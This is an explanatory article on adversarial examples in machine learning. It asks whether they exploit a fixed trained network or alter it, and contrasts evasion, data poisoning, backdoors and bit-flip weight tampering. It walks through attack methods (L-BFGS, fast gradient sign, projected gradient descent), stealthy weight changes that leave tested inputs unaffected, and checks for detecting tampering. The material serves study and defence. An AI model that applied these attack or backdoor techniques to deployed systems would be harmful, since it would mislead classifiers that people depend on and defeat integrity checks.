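# Do adversarial examples exploit a fixed trained network or change the classifier?

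## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. The classifier might identify what a photograph shows, or detect spam or malware. In the standard case, the attacker exploits a fixed trained network by changing only the input. The network's parameters and the way it computes its answer stay the same.

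Attacks on physical objects can mislead a classifier without access to the memory where its numbers are stored. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, describes one attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and another in which they printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition systems.

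Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that hardly perceptible changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently developed the same kind of attack and called it evasion. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first appeared in 2013, slightly before the other. They assume the attacker can modify test data, up to a maximum distance from the original, but cannot alter the training data.

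So the answer for the standard case is partly a matter of definition, because an attack that altered the classifier would have another name. Definitions don't settle whether a particular error in a deployed system belongs to the standard case. Some other attacks do change the classifier, and the result can look the same from outside, since in both cases the system may work well until somebody shows it a picture with an odd patch in the corner. The word "representation" also causes confusion. Writers on ordinary adversarial examples often say that a perturbation changes the network's representation of an image, but only one of the word's two meanings involves a change to the network.

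### Classifiers, weights and perturbations

A classifier is a function *f* that assigns each input *x* one of a set of labels. In a neural network, the function depends on many numbers called weights, or parameters. These are written together as θ, and the classifier is written *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*). During training, an algorithm works through examples with known labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Inference applies the trained function to new inputs, ordinarily without changing the weights.

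Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes machine learning as a pipeline in which a learning algorithm uses training data to produce the parameters θ, and the model then uses θ to turn a test input into an output. What he calls training set poisoning changes the data from which θ is learned, whereas adversarial examples are test inputs supplied after θ has its final value.

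When the network processes an input, each unit computes a value called its activation. Szegedy and colleagues write φ(*x*) for the activations of one layer on the input *x*. Processing another input replaces these activations but does not change the trained weights.

The perturbation *r* is the difference between the altered input and the original, so the network receives *x* + *r*. Researchers measure its size with a norm. The ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, such as one pixel's brightness. With the weights written in, the problem that Szegedy and colleagues set their attack is

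$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here *l* is a label the attacker has picked, and the last condition keeps each of the *m* pixel values within its legal range. The attacker searches over *r*, and the weights θ are constants.

A misclassification is targeted when the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, as here, and untargeted when any wrong label will do. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first ten years, calls these error-specific and error-generic evasion, respectively. Goodfellow illustrates the difference with a person trying to get past a face recognition system into a secure building. She needs the system to mistake her for someone with access, so an arbitrary error isn't enough.

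Most experiments cap the size of *r*. Goodfellow says the cap is there to guarantee that the true label has not changed, and he calls the usual explanation, that the change should be invisible, a common misconception. If a perturbation turns a 3 into an actual 8, then the answer "8" is correct, and a small enough perturbation can't do that. He also prefers a broader definition of an adversarial example, as any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, with or without a small perturbation, and whether or not the attempt succeeds. The narrower definition is more useful here, where an adversarial example is an altered input on which a trained classifier errs, with the classifier left unchanged. Under either definition, the attacker supplies an input to a model that already exists.

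Knowing a network's weights is different from being able to change them. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and uses them to compute a good perturbation. In a black-box attack, she can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Both kinds of attacker can succeed without being able to change the weights. Biggio and colleagues' model of the adversary separates what she knows from what she can modify. Their attacker with "perfect knowledge" knows the complete trained model but can still change only the test data.

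### Two senses of "changing the representation"

In the first sense, a representation is the set of activations that one input produces. Every adversarial example that alters the output of an ordinary network changes the representation in this sense, because a different output requires different activations. Any other change of input, such as swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, also changes the activations without modifying the network.

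In the second sense, the learned representation is the mapping from all possible inputs to activations. Training produced that mapping, and changing it requires changing the weights or another stored value that the network uses in its computation.

A single unit shows the difference between changing an activation and changing the classifier. Suppose the unit has weights 2 and −1, so it outputs 2*a* − *b* for an input (*a*, *b*), and the label is "positive" whenever the output is above zero. The input (1, 1) gives 1, which is positive. If an attacker lowers the first number to 0.4, the output becomes 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and the label flips. The attack changes the activation but not the weights or the threshold, so an unaltered input such as (2, 1) still gives 3.

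Suppose instead that she leaves the input at (1, 1) and changes the first weight from 2 to 0.8. The unit again outputs −0.2, and the label flips. But the output for (2, 1), an input she did not touch, also falls from 3 to 0.6. Changing the input and changing the weight produce the same wrong output for the attacked input, but only changing the weight can alter the outputs for other inputs.

Displaced activations recorded during an attack are therefore not, on their own, evidence that the network has changed. For an ordinary adversarial example, a sentence like "the perturbation corrupts the model's internal representation" is true in the first sense and false in the second. Much of the disagreement over the question comes from switching between the two senses.

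### Four ways to cause an error, and when each happens

An attacker who wants a classifier to err has four broad options.

| Cause of the error | What the attacker alters | When | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input (evasion) | An input, or a pattern to add to many inputs | After training, at inference | None |
| Poisoned training data | Examples or labels in the training set | Before or during training | Training arrives at different weights |
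| Planted backdoor | Usually the training data, sometimes the training code or the weights; later also the input, by adding a trigger | Planting usually during training, triggering at inference | The weights come to encode a response to the trigger |
| Direct tampering | The stored weights | After training, in some cases while the model is running | The stored values change |

Poisoned data changes which classifier training produces, but it need not alter one that already exists. "Changed" here therefore means different from the classifier that clean data would have produced. A backdoor is a planted change that has no apparent effect until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

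The distinction between attacks that change the learner and attacks that don't predates the current wave of deep learning. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues set out an early taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Researchers in this line of work distinguish causative attacks, which alter the training process, from exploratory attacks, which exploit existing weaknesses.

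The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) sorts attacks first by stage. Poisoning attacks take place during training, when a model learns its parameters, and evasion attacks take place during deployment, when it makes predictions on new data. The taxonomy also lists the capabilities an attacker might have. Control of the training data, the model's parameters or the source code lets an attacker change the classifier, while control of the test data or query access (the ability to send inputs and read the outputs) does not.

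Direct tampering fits this scheme badly. Vassilev and colleagues file it under "model poisoning" and place poisoning in the training stage, yet they describe model poisoning as an attempt to modify the *trained* model directly. Recent hardware attacks stretch the category further. *ROBBIN* (2026) deals with Rowhammer, a technique that uses electrical disturbance between neighbouring cells to flip bits in a computer's memory, and applies it to a model during inference. With weights in the common 32-bit format, one flipped bit in the wrong place can change a weight by orders of magnitude. An attack like that happens at deployment, and it changes the classifier. So the stage of an attack is a good first guide to whether the classifier has changed, but a fallible one, and the safer thing to ask is whether any stored value is different. (A classifier that goes on learning while in use blurs the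 stages in another way, since today's input may be tomorrow's training data.)

Backdoors cause the most confusion because they involve both training and testing. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, although they also include backdoors introduced through the source code or the model's parameters. In each case, the attacker finishes by presenting an altered input, as in evasion. The taxonomy also describes universal perturbations, which are single small patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and these work on networks that nobody has tampered with. An observer who sees only an added pattern and a wrong label can't tell whether the attacker used a backdoor or a universal perturbation.

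### What each explanation predicts

An error on an altered input can be explained in two ways. The first is that the trained network was always going to get this input wrong. The function *f*<sub>θ</sub> has a value for every possible input once training ends, and the attacker found an input where that value is wrong. The second is that someone changed the network, which would otherwise have answered correctly. These explanations make different predictions, though the differences are not entirely clear-cut.

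If an attack leaves the network unchanged, every clean input, meaning one that no attacker has altered, gets exactly the output it got before the attack, apart from any rounding or deliberate randomness the system always had. This is a much stronger prediction than "accuracy stays about the same", and the difference matters because a competent attacker who does change the network will try to preserve its accuracy. *BridgeHammer* (2026), another paper on flipping bits in memory, gives the standard aims of a backdoor attack as a high success rate on triggered inputs and clean accuracy close to the original model's. Clumsier changes are easier to notice. Poisoning that aims to make a model useless lowers its ordinary performance measures, and *ROBBIN* warns that stray bit flips can wreck a model outright. A drop in clean accuracy on the same test data is therefore good evidence that the network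 changed, but steady clean accuracy is only weak evidence that it didn't.

A reference copy of the model's weights, saved somewhere trustworthy before the suspected attack, is more informative. If the network is unchanged, the reference copy will make the same error on the same altered input, with the same activations throughout. If someone has changed the network, the reference copy should get the input right where the suspect model gets it wrong. A copy saved after the tampering is useless for this purpose because it contains the same changes. If the training data was poisoned from the start, no clean copy ever existed, and the nearest substitute is a new model trained on data that the investigator trusts.

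The reference copy can mislead when an attacker designs a trigger by studying the trained network and then retrains the network to respond to it, as in the TrojNN attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Such a trigger might already cause some errors in the untouched model. The investigator would then have to compare how often each copy errs over many inputs, since a single shared error would not prove that the network was unchanged.

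Neither explanation lets us predict with confidence whether an adversarial example will also fool a separately trained network. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning they fool networks other than the one they were made for, but Goodfellow notes that they don't always do so. When one does transfer, it shows that a network the attacker never touched can make the error. A failure to transfer is not evidence of tampering, because separately trained networks have different weights and may make errors on different inputs.

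The last prediction concerns removing the perturbation. If the network is unchanged, the original input gets its original label again with no repair to the model. Under poisoning without a trigger, or direct tampering aimed at particular inputs, there is no perturbation to remove, and the model keeps misclassifying the clean input until someone restores or retrains the weights. Recovery does not prove that the classifier was never changed, because a backdoor is designed to leave clean inputs unaffected, so removing its trigger also brings back the correct label. To distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary adversarial example, the investigator has to put the pattern back on the image and run it through the reference copy.

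## What the mathematics says about changing inputs and changing weights

In the single-unit example, changing the input and changing a weight gave the same wrong output, but only the weight change affected the output for another input. A little algebra extends this comparison to whole networks and shows which weight changes can go undetected when the network is tested on other inputs.

### One loss and two gradients

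Training a network and attacking it take almost the same calculation. Both start from the loss, written here as *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) because it depends on the weights θ, the input *x* and the correct label *y*. Both then use a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each weight, or each input value, increases. The simplest training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y),$$

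where η is a small step size and ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the gradient with respect to the weights. The input is a constant here. (In practice, training averages the gradient over many examples.) The simplest attack is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y).$$

The attacker differentiates the loss with respect to the input and holds the weights θ constant. She adds the gradient instead of subtracting it because she wants the loss to rise. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for computing gradients, can give the gradients with respect to both the input and the weights for the same image.

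In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which was not about attacks, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to see what a trained image classifier had learned about a class. They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the score for that class was high. They compare this procedure to training, with the one difference that the optimisation changes the image and leaves the trained weights fixed.

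Suppose a classifier takes an input *x* of four numbers and has weights *w* = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score, *w*·*x*, then labels the input "positive" if the score is above zero. The input *x* = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.15, so the classifier labels it "positive", which we assume is correct.

The gradient of this score with respect to *x* is *w*, and its gradient with respect to *w* is *x*. For the common logistic loss, log(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>) for a score *s*, the gradients are these vectors multiplied by about −0.46. A training step with η = 0.1 therefore adds about 0.046*x* to the weights, and the score of *x* rises from 0.15 to 0.19. The score of a second clean input, (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5), also rises, from 0.10 to 0.14, although the step did not use it. An attack step moves *x* in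 the direction opposite to *w* without changing the weights, so the second input keeps its score.

### How an attacker computes the perturbation

The problem that Szegedy and colleagues set their attack, finding the smallest perturbation *r* that produces the label *l*, is hard to solve exactly, so they moved the requirement about the label into the quantity to be minimised:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

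The number *c* weights the size of the perturbation against the loss on the target label. They searched for a value of *c* at which the network labels the result *l*, and solved the problem for each value with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, adapted to respect the pixel limits. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), but a neural network's loss isn't, so the result is approximate. For the four-input classifier, the shortest route to a score of zero runs directly against *w*, and any step in that direction longer than 0.15, or 0.075 per coordinate, flips the label.

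Later papers usually write the perturbation as δ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimisation with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Each coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.1, the example gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The altered input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5), and its score is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. The predicted label is now wrong, but the weights *w* are still (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

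Adding δ to the input changes the score by *w*·δ, because *w*·(*x* + δ) = *w*·*x* + *w*·δ. The sign step makes this change as negative as the cap on δ allows. If the input has *n* coordinates and the weights have average magnitude *m*, the score shifts by ε*mn*, which here is 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2. With 10,000 coordinates and weights of the same average size, changing each coordinate by 0.00004 would shift the score just as far. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. The sign step is the worst perturbation within the cap for a linear classifier like this one, but it is an informed guess for a deep network, because the gradient may change once *x* moves.

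Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the multi-step form of the sign method:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest permitted point whenever a step goes past the cap on the perturbation. The superscript *t* counts the steps, and only *x* has one because θ is the same at every step. In the four-input example, the gradient never changes direction, so two steps of 0.05 take the score from 0.15 to 0.05 and then to −0.05. The attack therefore ends at the same point as the single step did.

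Mądry and colleagues also put attack and training into one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches over permitted perturbations with θ held constant. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the attack. Together they make up adversarial training, a defence in which the defender changes the classifier by choosing to train on the altered inputs. Each attack ends before the defender updates the weights.

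### A weight change with the same effect

For any one input, there is usually a weight change that does exactly what the attack did. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. The perturbation changes the layer's output from *Wx* to *Wx* + *W*δ. To get the same output from the unaltered *x*, a saboteur needs a change Δ*W* for which Δ*W* *x* = *W*δ. One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}.$$

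Multiplying the matrix by *x* confirms this, because *x*<sup>⊤</sup>*x* = ‖*x*‖² cancels the denominator and leaves *W*δ. The matrix is called rank-one because every row is a multiple of the same vector, *x*. If *W* is the first layer and the rest of the network depends on the image only through *W*, every later layer receives exactly the same numbers as in the attack, however deep the network is.

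In the example, *W* is the single row *w*, *w*·δ is −0.2, and ‖*x*‖² is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.93. The weight change is therefore −0.2/0.93 times *x*, and the new weights are about (0.371, −0.586, 0.392, −0.586). The clean input *x* now scores −0.05, the same score the altered input had with the old weights.

That score cannot separate an altered input from altered weights, but the second clean input can. Under the input attack, (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) still scores 0.10. Under the weight change it scores about −0.11, and the classifier now gets it wrong. In general, the rank-one change shifts the output for another input *x*′ by

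$$W\delta\;\frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x\|^2},$$

so the side effect is large when *x*′ resembles *x*. In the example the fraction is 0.96/0.93, and the bystander moves slightly further than the target did. If pixel values run from zero upwards, the side effect disappears entirely only for images that have no lit pixel in common with *x*.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, use the same rank-one construction on language models. They want to detect confident wrong answers, and they hypothesize that small weight changes disturb these answers more than they disturb well-learned facts. Testing this directly takes a lot of computation, so they add random noise to the model's input and argue that this has approximately the same effect as changing the weights in the model's final block. They claim only a first-order approximation, valid for small perturbations,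 because the noise passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches that block.

Liew and colleagues call this relationship "Input-Parameter Isomorphism", which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports. The formula for Δ*W* contains both *x* and δ, so attacks on different images generally require different weight changes. Their experimental evidence is also indirect. In five of six comparisons, a detector based on input noise did at least as well as one based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They describe this as proof of the equivalence, but two detectors can identify errors about equally well without measuring the same thing.

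An attack that adds the same δ to every image, as a universal perturbation does, can be matched by a single change to the model. Since *W*(*x* + δ) = *Wx* + *W*δ for every *x*, adding the constant *W*δ to the layer's biases (stored constants that the layer adds to its output) has the same effect as the attack. In the example, that means subtracting 0.2 from every score. Clean images still distinguish the two, because the changed biases also distort the scores of unperturbed images.

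The approximation also works in the other direction. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) treats a small change to a pretrained language model's weights as a shift in its logits, the raw scores from which it picks the next token (a word or piece of a word). A linear estimate of the shift reproduced 89.7% of the changes in top token that the real weight change caused, and agreement fell as the weight change grew. So the effect of a small weight change on a single input is mostly a shift in scores, which an altered input could also have caused.

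### What other inputs can reveal

The second input exposed the rank-one change because whoever made it did not try to preserve that input's score. A more careful saboteur would look for new weights that flip *x* and keep the second input at exactly 0.10. She can find them because there are four weights and only two requirements. Adding about (−0.98, −0.18, 0.49, 0.53) to *w* works. She could also add (0.2, −0.5, 0, 0.2) to *w*, which leaves both scores unchanged because this vector is orthogonal to both inputs (its dot product with each is zero). A third clean input, (0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3), exposes both changes.

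| What someone altered | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The first input, by δ | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The weights, by the rank-one change | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| The weights, sparing the second input | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| The weights, orthogonally to the first two inputs | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

An investigator who tested only the first two inputs could not distinguish the input attack from the change in the fourth row, and would miss the change in the last row entirely. Testing more inputs helps. For a linear layer, if the tested inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and there are as many of them as there are numbers in each input, any nonzero weight change will alter the layer's output on at least one of them. Four such inputs would be enough here. A final layer that takes 512 numbers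 would need 512, and after testing only 100, each row of weights could still change in at least 412 independent directions without affecting the outputs on the tested inputs. The investigator also has to compare scores, not only labels. A backdoor that doesn't affect clean inputs can go undetected for a similar reason, because the test doesn't include the inputs that trigger it.

Convolutional layers complicate the equivalence because they apply the same small filter at every position in the image. Each weight therefore acts in many places, and the rank-one formula would generally require a different value in each. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, handle this by listing the image's overlapping patches in a matrix and treating the filters as weights that multiply it. Even then, an exact match may not exist. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image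 has 27 weights, but its output on a padded 32 × 32 image has 1,024 values, so 27 unknowns would have to satisfy 1,024 equations. When no exact solution exists, their formula gives the least-squares fit.

That limit applies to matching an attack inside the convolutional layer. Image classifiers often end in a fully connected layer, and a rank-one change to that layer's weights can still reproduce the attacked output exactly. The weight change would leave the activations in earlier layers as they were, whereas an altered image changes them, so someone who can inspect the network has evidence beyond the output for telling the two apart.

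### The smallest weight change that flips a label

Evans and Tanner prove how small a weight change can be if it is to produce a given change in output. They pick one layer and collect the activations that reach it, for all the inputs of interest, as the columns of a matrix *R*. Then they work backwards from the desired logits to find *M*, the change needed in that layer's output. The smallest weight change that works is

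$$\Delta W^{*} = M R^{\dagger},$$

where *R*<sup>†</sup> is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. They measure size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. For a single input *x*, the pseudoinverse is *x*<sup>⊤</sup>/‖*x*‖², so the formula reduces to the rank-one change above. The proof is short. Any other solution equals this one plus a matrix *Q* with *QR* = 0, and the squared sizes of the two parts add, so including *Q* can only make the change bigger. *Q* is also the general form of the hidden change in the last row of the table, which the inputs in *R* cannot detect.

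For the four-input classifier, the rank-one weight change has size 0.2/‖*x*‖, or about 0.21. A smaller change of 0.15/‖*x*‖, or about 0.16, is enough to bring the score to zero. That is close to 0.15, the size of the shortest input perturbation that does the same. The two figures measure changes to different things, weights and inputs, so their closeness does not make either attack more likely.

Changing the output for one input while preserving it for another can require a much larger weight change. The smallest change that flips the first input and keeps the second at 0.10 has size about 1.23, six times that of the plain rank-one change and larger than the whole weight vector, which has length 1. The change is so large because the two inputs point in nearly the same direction, so the weights can separate them only by amplifying the small difference between them. In Evans and Tanner's formula,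 this appears as a large pseudoinverse. A layer with thousands of inputs may leave more room for such a change, but clean inputs that resemble the target still constrain it most.

To test the formula, Evans and Tanner trained a five-layer network on a toy problem with two input numbers and four classes. They then retrained one layer at a time to flip the label of a single input, with a penalty on the size of the weight change. Under the weakest penalty, retraining any of the five layers flipped the label, with changes between 1.3 and 3.9 times the theoretical minimum. Under a stronger penalty, only retraining either of the last two layers flipped it, with changes of 0.110 and 0.112 against minimums of 0.104 and 0.105. Under the strongest penalty, every change was below its minimum and no label flipped.

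The agreement is good, but the theorem gives only the smallest change in one layer that produces one particular set of logits, which is not always the smallest change that flips the label. Evans and Tanner chose logits that lower the correct class and raise its nearest rival by equal amounts. This choice gives the smallest change in the final layer, but in an earlier layer another set of logits with the same wrong label might need a smaller one. The theorem also requires the later layers to be invertible near the point in question. The common ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero, can break that condition, and so does pooling, which merges neighbouring values. In such cases the method can still give a change that works, though usually not the smallest. There is no formula for changing several layers at once, only a proof that allowing more layers to change never increases the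 minimum change needed.

A second theorem covers every kind of flip, at the cost of precision. Let γ be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. Let *L*<sub>θ</sub> be a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far the logits can move per unit of weight change when the input stays the same. Any weight change Δθ that flips the label must then satisfy

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L_\theta}.$$

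Flipping the prediction requires closing the gap of γ between the correct logit and its rival. The smallest move that does this lowers the correct logit by γ/2 and raises the rival by γ/2, which shifts the logits a distance of γ/√2. *L*<sub>θ</sub> limits how far the logits can move per unit of weight change.

In an earlier paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai, Hsu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how far the gap between two classes' scores could shift if every weight in a layer moved by up to ε. For the final layer, the bound is 2ε‖*z*‖<sub>1</sub>, where ‖*z*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the sizes of the activations entering it. This closely resembles the calculation for the fast gradient sign step, with activations in place of weights. For earlier layers, the bound is multiplied by a worst-case factor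 for the layers that follow, and Evans and Tanner judge it far less precise than their exact formula.

Evans and Tanner applied their bound to one input and a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, which they had trained to contain a backdoor that pruning activates. Pruning shrinks a network by setting its smallest weights to zero. The input's margin was 2.55. Under the bound, removing 10% of the weights could reduce that margin by at most 1.61, which is too little to flip the label. The bound no longer ruled out a flip from 11% upwards, and the label flipped at 17%. They call the threshold provable under their assumptions, which include the value of *L*<sub>θ</sub>. They estimated this value from the network's behaviour close to its current weights, so it can miss steeper behaviour further away.

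With a reliable value of *L*<sub>θ</sub>, the bound could help an investigator whose suspect model differs slightly from the reference copy, perhaps because someone compressed it for a phone. She would run the altered image through the reference copy and measure the margin. If the copy classifies the image correctly and the two sets of weights differ by less than the bound, that difference cannot explain an error by the suspect model on that image.

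## Experiments on a single network held fixed

The equations for an attack hold the weights θ constant by definition. In an experiment, though, the weights are numbers in a computer's memory, and attack code looks a lot like training code. This raises the question of how researchers know that the weights didn't change during the attack.

### Ostriches and random noise

Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, then a leading image classifier. They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for a small perturbation of each that would make AlexNet label it "ostrich". AlexNet gave that label to every altered image in their published sample, which they say they chose at random. The root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 images. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, as in their other experiments, that is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a typical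 digital image.

Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, to test whether any disturbance of this size would make a network like AlexNet fail. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left accuracy at 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits.

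That comparison is loose because the paper does not name the classifier that scored 51%, but the paper later gives a tighter one. Three networks each misclassified every test digit that carried a perturbation made for that network, with average standard deviations between 0.058 and 0.062. Gaussian noise of similar size (standard deviation 0.06) on the same digits barely raised the networks' error, from 2.0%–2.1% without distortion to 2.2%–2.6%.

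The error therefore comes from the perturbation's direction, not from its size alone. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that noise has little effect because zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, such as the weights, so the effects of individual pixels mostly cancel. In the four-input classifier from the previous section, moving every coordinate by 0.1 against the weights flipped the label. If a coin toss decides the direction of each move, only one of the sixteen possible patterns flips it.

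The gap between adversarial perturbations and random noise widens as the number of inputs grows. For a linear classifier with *n* inputs, a perturbation aimed directly against the weights shifts the score about √*n* times as far as typical noise of the same size. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives a factor of 28. By this rough estimate, noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.7 to match a perturbation of 0.06. That is consistent with the result that noise with a standard deviation of 1 left half the digits correctly labelled.

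Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked the Inception v3 network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they aimed at the label the network considered least likely. The share of images labelled correctly fell from 78.3% without an attack to 23.3% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, 5.5% when it could change by up to 4, and 0.7% when it could change by up to 16. These figures don't measure how often the network gave the target label. The three attacks used the same network and images, and differed only in the limit on pixel changes and the number of iterations, which rose with the limit.

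### A full test for an unchanged network

The noise control cannot detect tampering, because a network with a planted backdoor would also respond to its trigger but not to random noise. The control also would not catch an experimenter who gives the optimiser the wrong list of variables and so trains the network while believing that she is attacking it.

A test that covers these possibilities needs a few more steps, most of which take little effort. One is to compute a checksum, a short code calculated from stored values. The code will almost certainly change if even one bit of those values changes.

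| Step | Alternative it excludes |
|---|---|
| Freeze the weights and the stored statistics (running averages that some layers use to rescale activations, and which can drift during testing) | The network goes on adjusting itself during the experiment |
| Record a checksum of all stored values, and the scores for a set of clean inputs | None yet, but later steps need this baseline |
| Run the attack, then compare checksums | The attack altered a stored value |
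| Run the clean inputs again and compare scores | Something outside the checksum changed, such as the code that resizes images |
| Remove the perturbation from the attacked image | The network already misclassified the original, or the error outlasts the perturbation |
| Try the altered image on a trusted reference copy | Someone changed the network before the first checksum |
| Replace the perturbation with random noise of equal size | Any disturbance of that size causes the error |

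The checksum has to cover the values the network is using in working memory, because if an attacker flips bits there, the model file on disk still has its old checksum. Re-running clean inputs can miss changes that a checksum would detect, because, as the previous section showed, someone can change the weights without affecting the scores of any given set of inputs.

Only comparison with the reference copy can detect a backdoor planted before the experiment began. A backdoored network would pass the other checks in the table because its checksums would match, its clean inputs would keep their scores, removing the trigger would restore the right label, and noise would not change its predictions. The reference copy still has the limits described earlier.

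Random noise used for comparison should match the attack in both size and number of attempts. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has the same cap as a sign-method perturbation but is only about 58% as large in the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm, because most of its values fall well inside the cap. The attack also gets many attempts, so the noise should too. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses both problems by comparing 50 optimisation steps with 50 random perturbations, each of which moves every pixel value up or down by the full 4/255.

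*FlyHack* (2026) attacks a model of a fly's visual system and compares the attack with two controls. The first is ten draws of uniform noise at the same amplitude as the attack. The second is a plain striped pattern moving in the opposite direction, which is the obvious way to change the direction of motion the model detects. Comparing the attack with this pattern measures how much the attack gains from its careful design.

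### What published studies check

Most of the studies discussed here assume a fixed network in their set-up. Goodfellow points out that a white-box study implies that the defender moves first, settling on a model before the attacker begins. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) makes this explicit in its threat model, where the attacker has full knowledge of the parameters but can modify only the input image.

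*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) describes an attack "against the frozen public encoder weights" of a world model, a network that a planner uses to predict the results of its actions. In one version, the attacker perturbs only the goal image, once, before the task starts. The live camera images stay clean, but the planner works towards the wrong goal. Because the weights are public, anyone can download a reference copy.

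Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor the 2018 reprogramming study described below reports checking the weights before and after an attack. Yang and Zhou (2026) came closer in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, where they attacked six networks that match images with text and recorded hashes (a kind of checksum) of the model files. Another laboratory could use these hashes to confirm that it had the same models, but showing that the values in memory were the same after each attack would take a second set of hashes.

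The missing checksums are weak grounds for doubting that the weights stayed fixed. Standard attack code updates only the pixels, and a bug that accidentally trained the network would probably produce strange results on clean images. Szegedy and colleagues' noise results give some indirect support, because the networks that failed on every attacked digit labelled more than 97% of the noisy ones correctly. This support would be stronger if they had reported whether they ran the noise test after the attack. In a laboratory experiment on a known model, the statement "we froze the weights" is believable, even though it describes the procedure rather than reporting a measurement.

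### Targeted attacks on current models

Recent work has moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. As with classifiers, the attacker changes the pixels while the weights stay constant.

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an openly available model that they kept "frozen throughout". They tried to make it describe 200 ordinary photographs as "A coconut." The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and ran in two stages of 500 steps. For 38 photographs, the first stage brought the loss below a preset threshold and the model then produced the word "coconut" when it wrote freely. Another 9 met the threshold but the model did not produce the word, and the remaining 153 did not meet it.

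The attack succeeded on 19% of the images by this criterion, far from the results on AlexNet. A low success rate is not evidence of whether the weights changed. An attacker who can't change the weights can only look for errors the trained function already makes near each image, and her method may not find one. The loss can also be misleading. Arokiaraj and colleagues calculated it while feeding the model the earlier words of the target caption, and it could fall close to zero even though the model still gave the correct description when generating a caption without those words.

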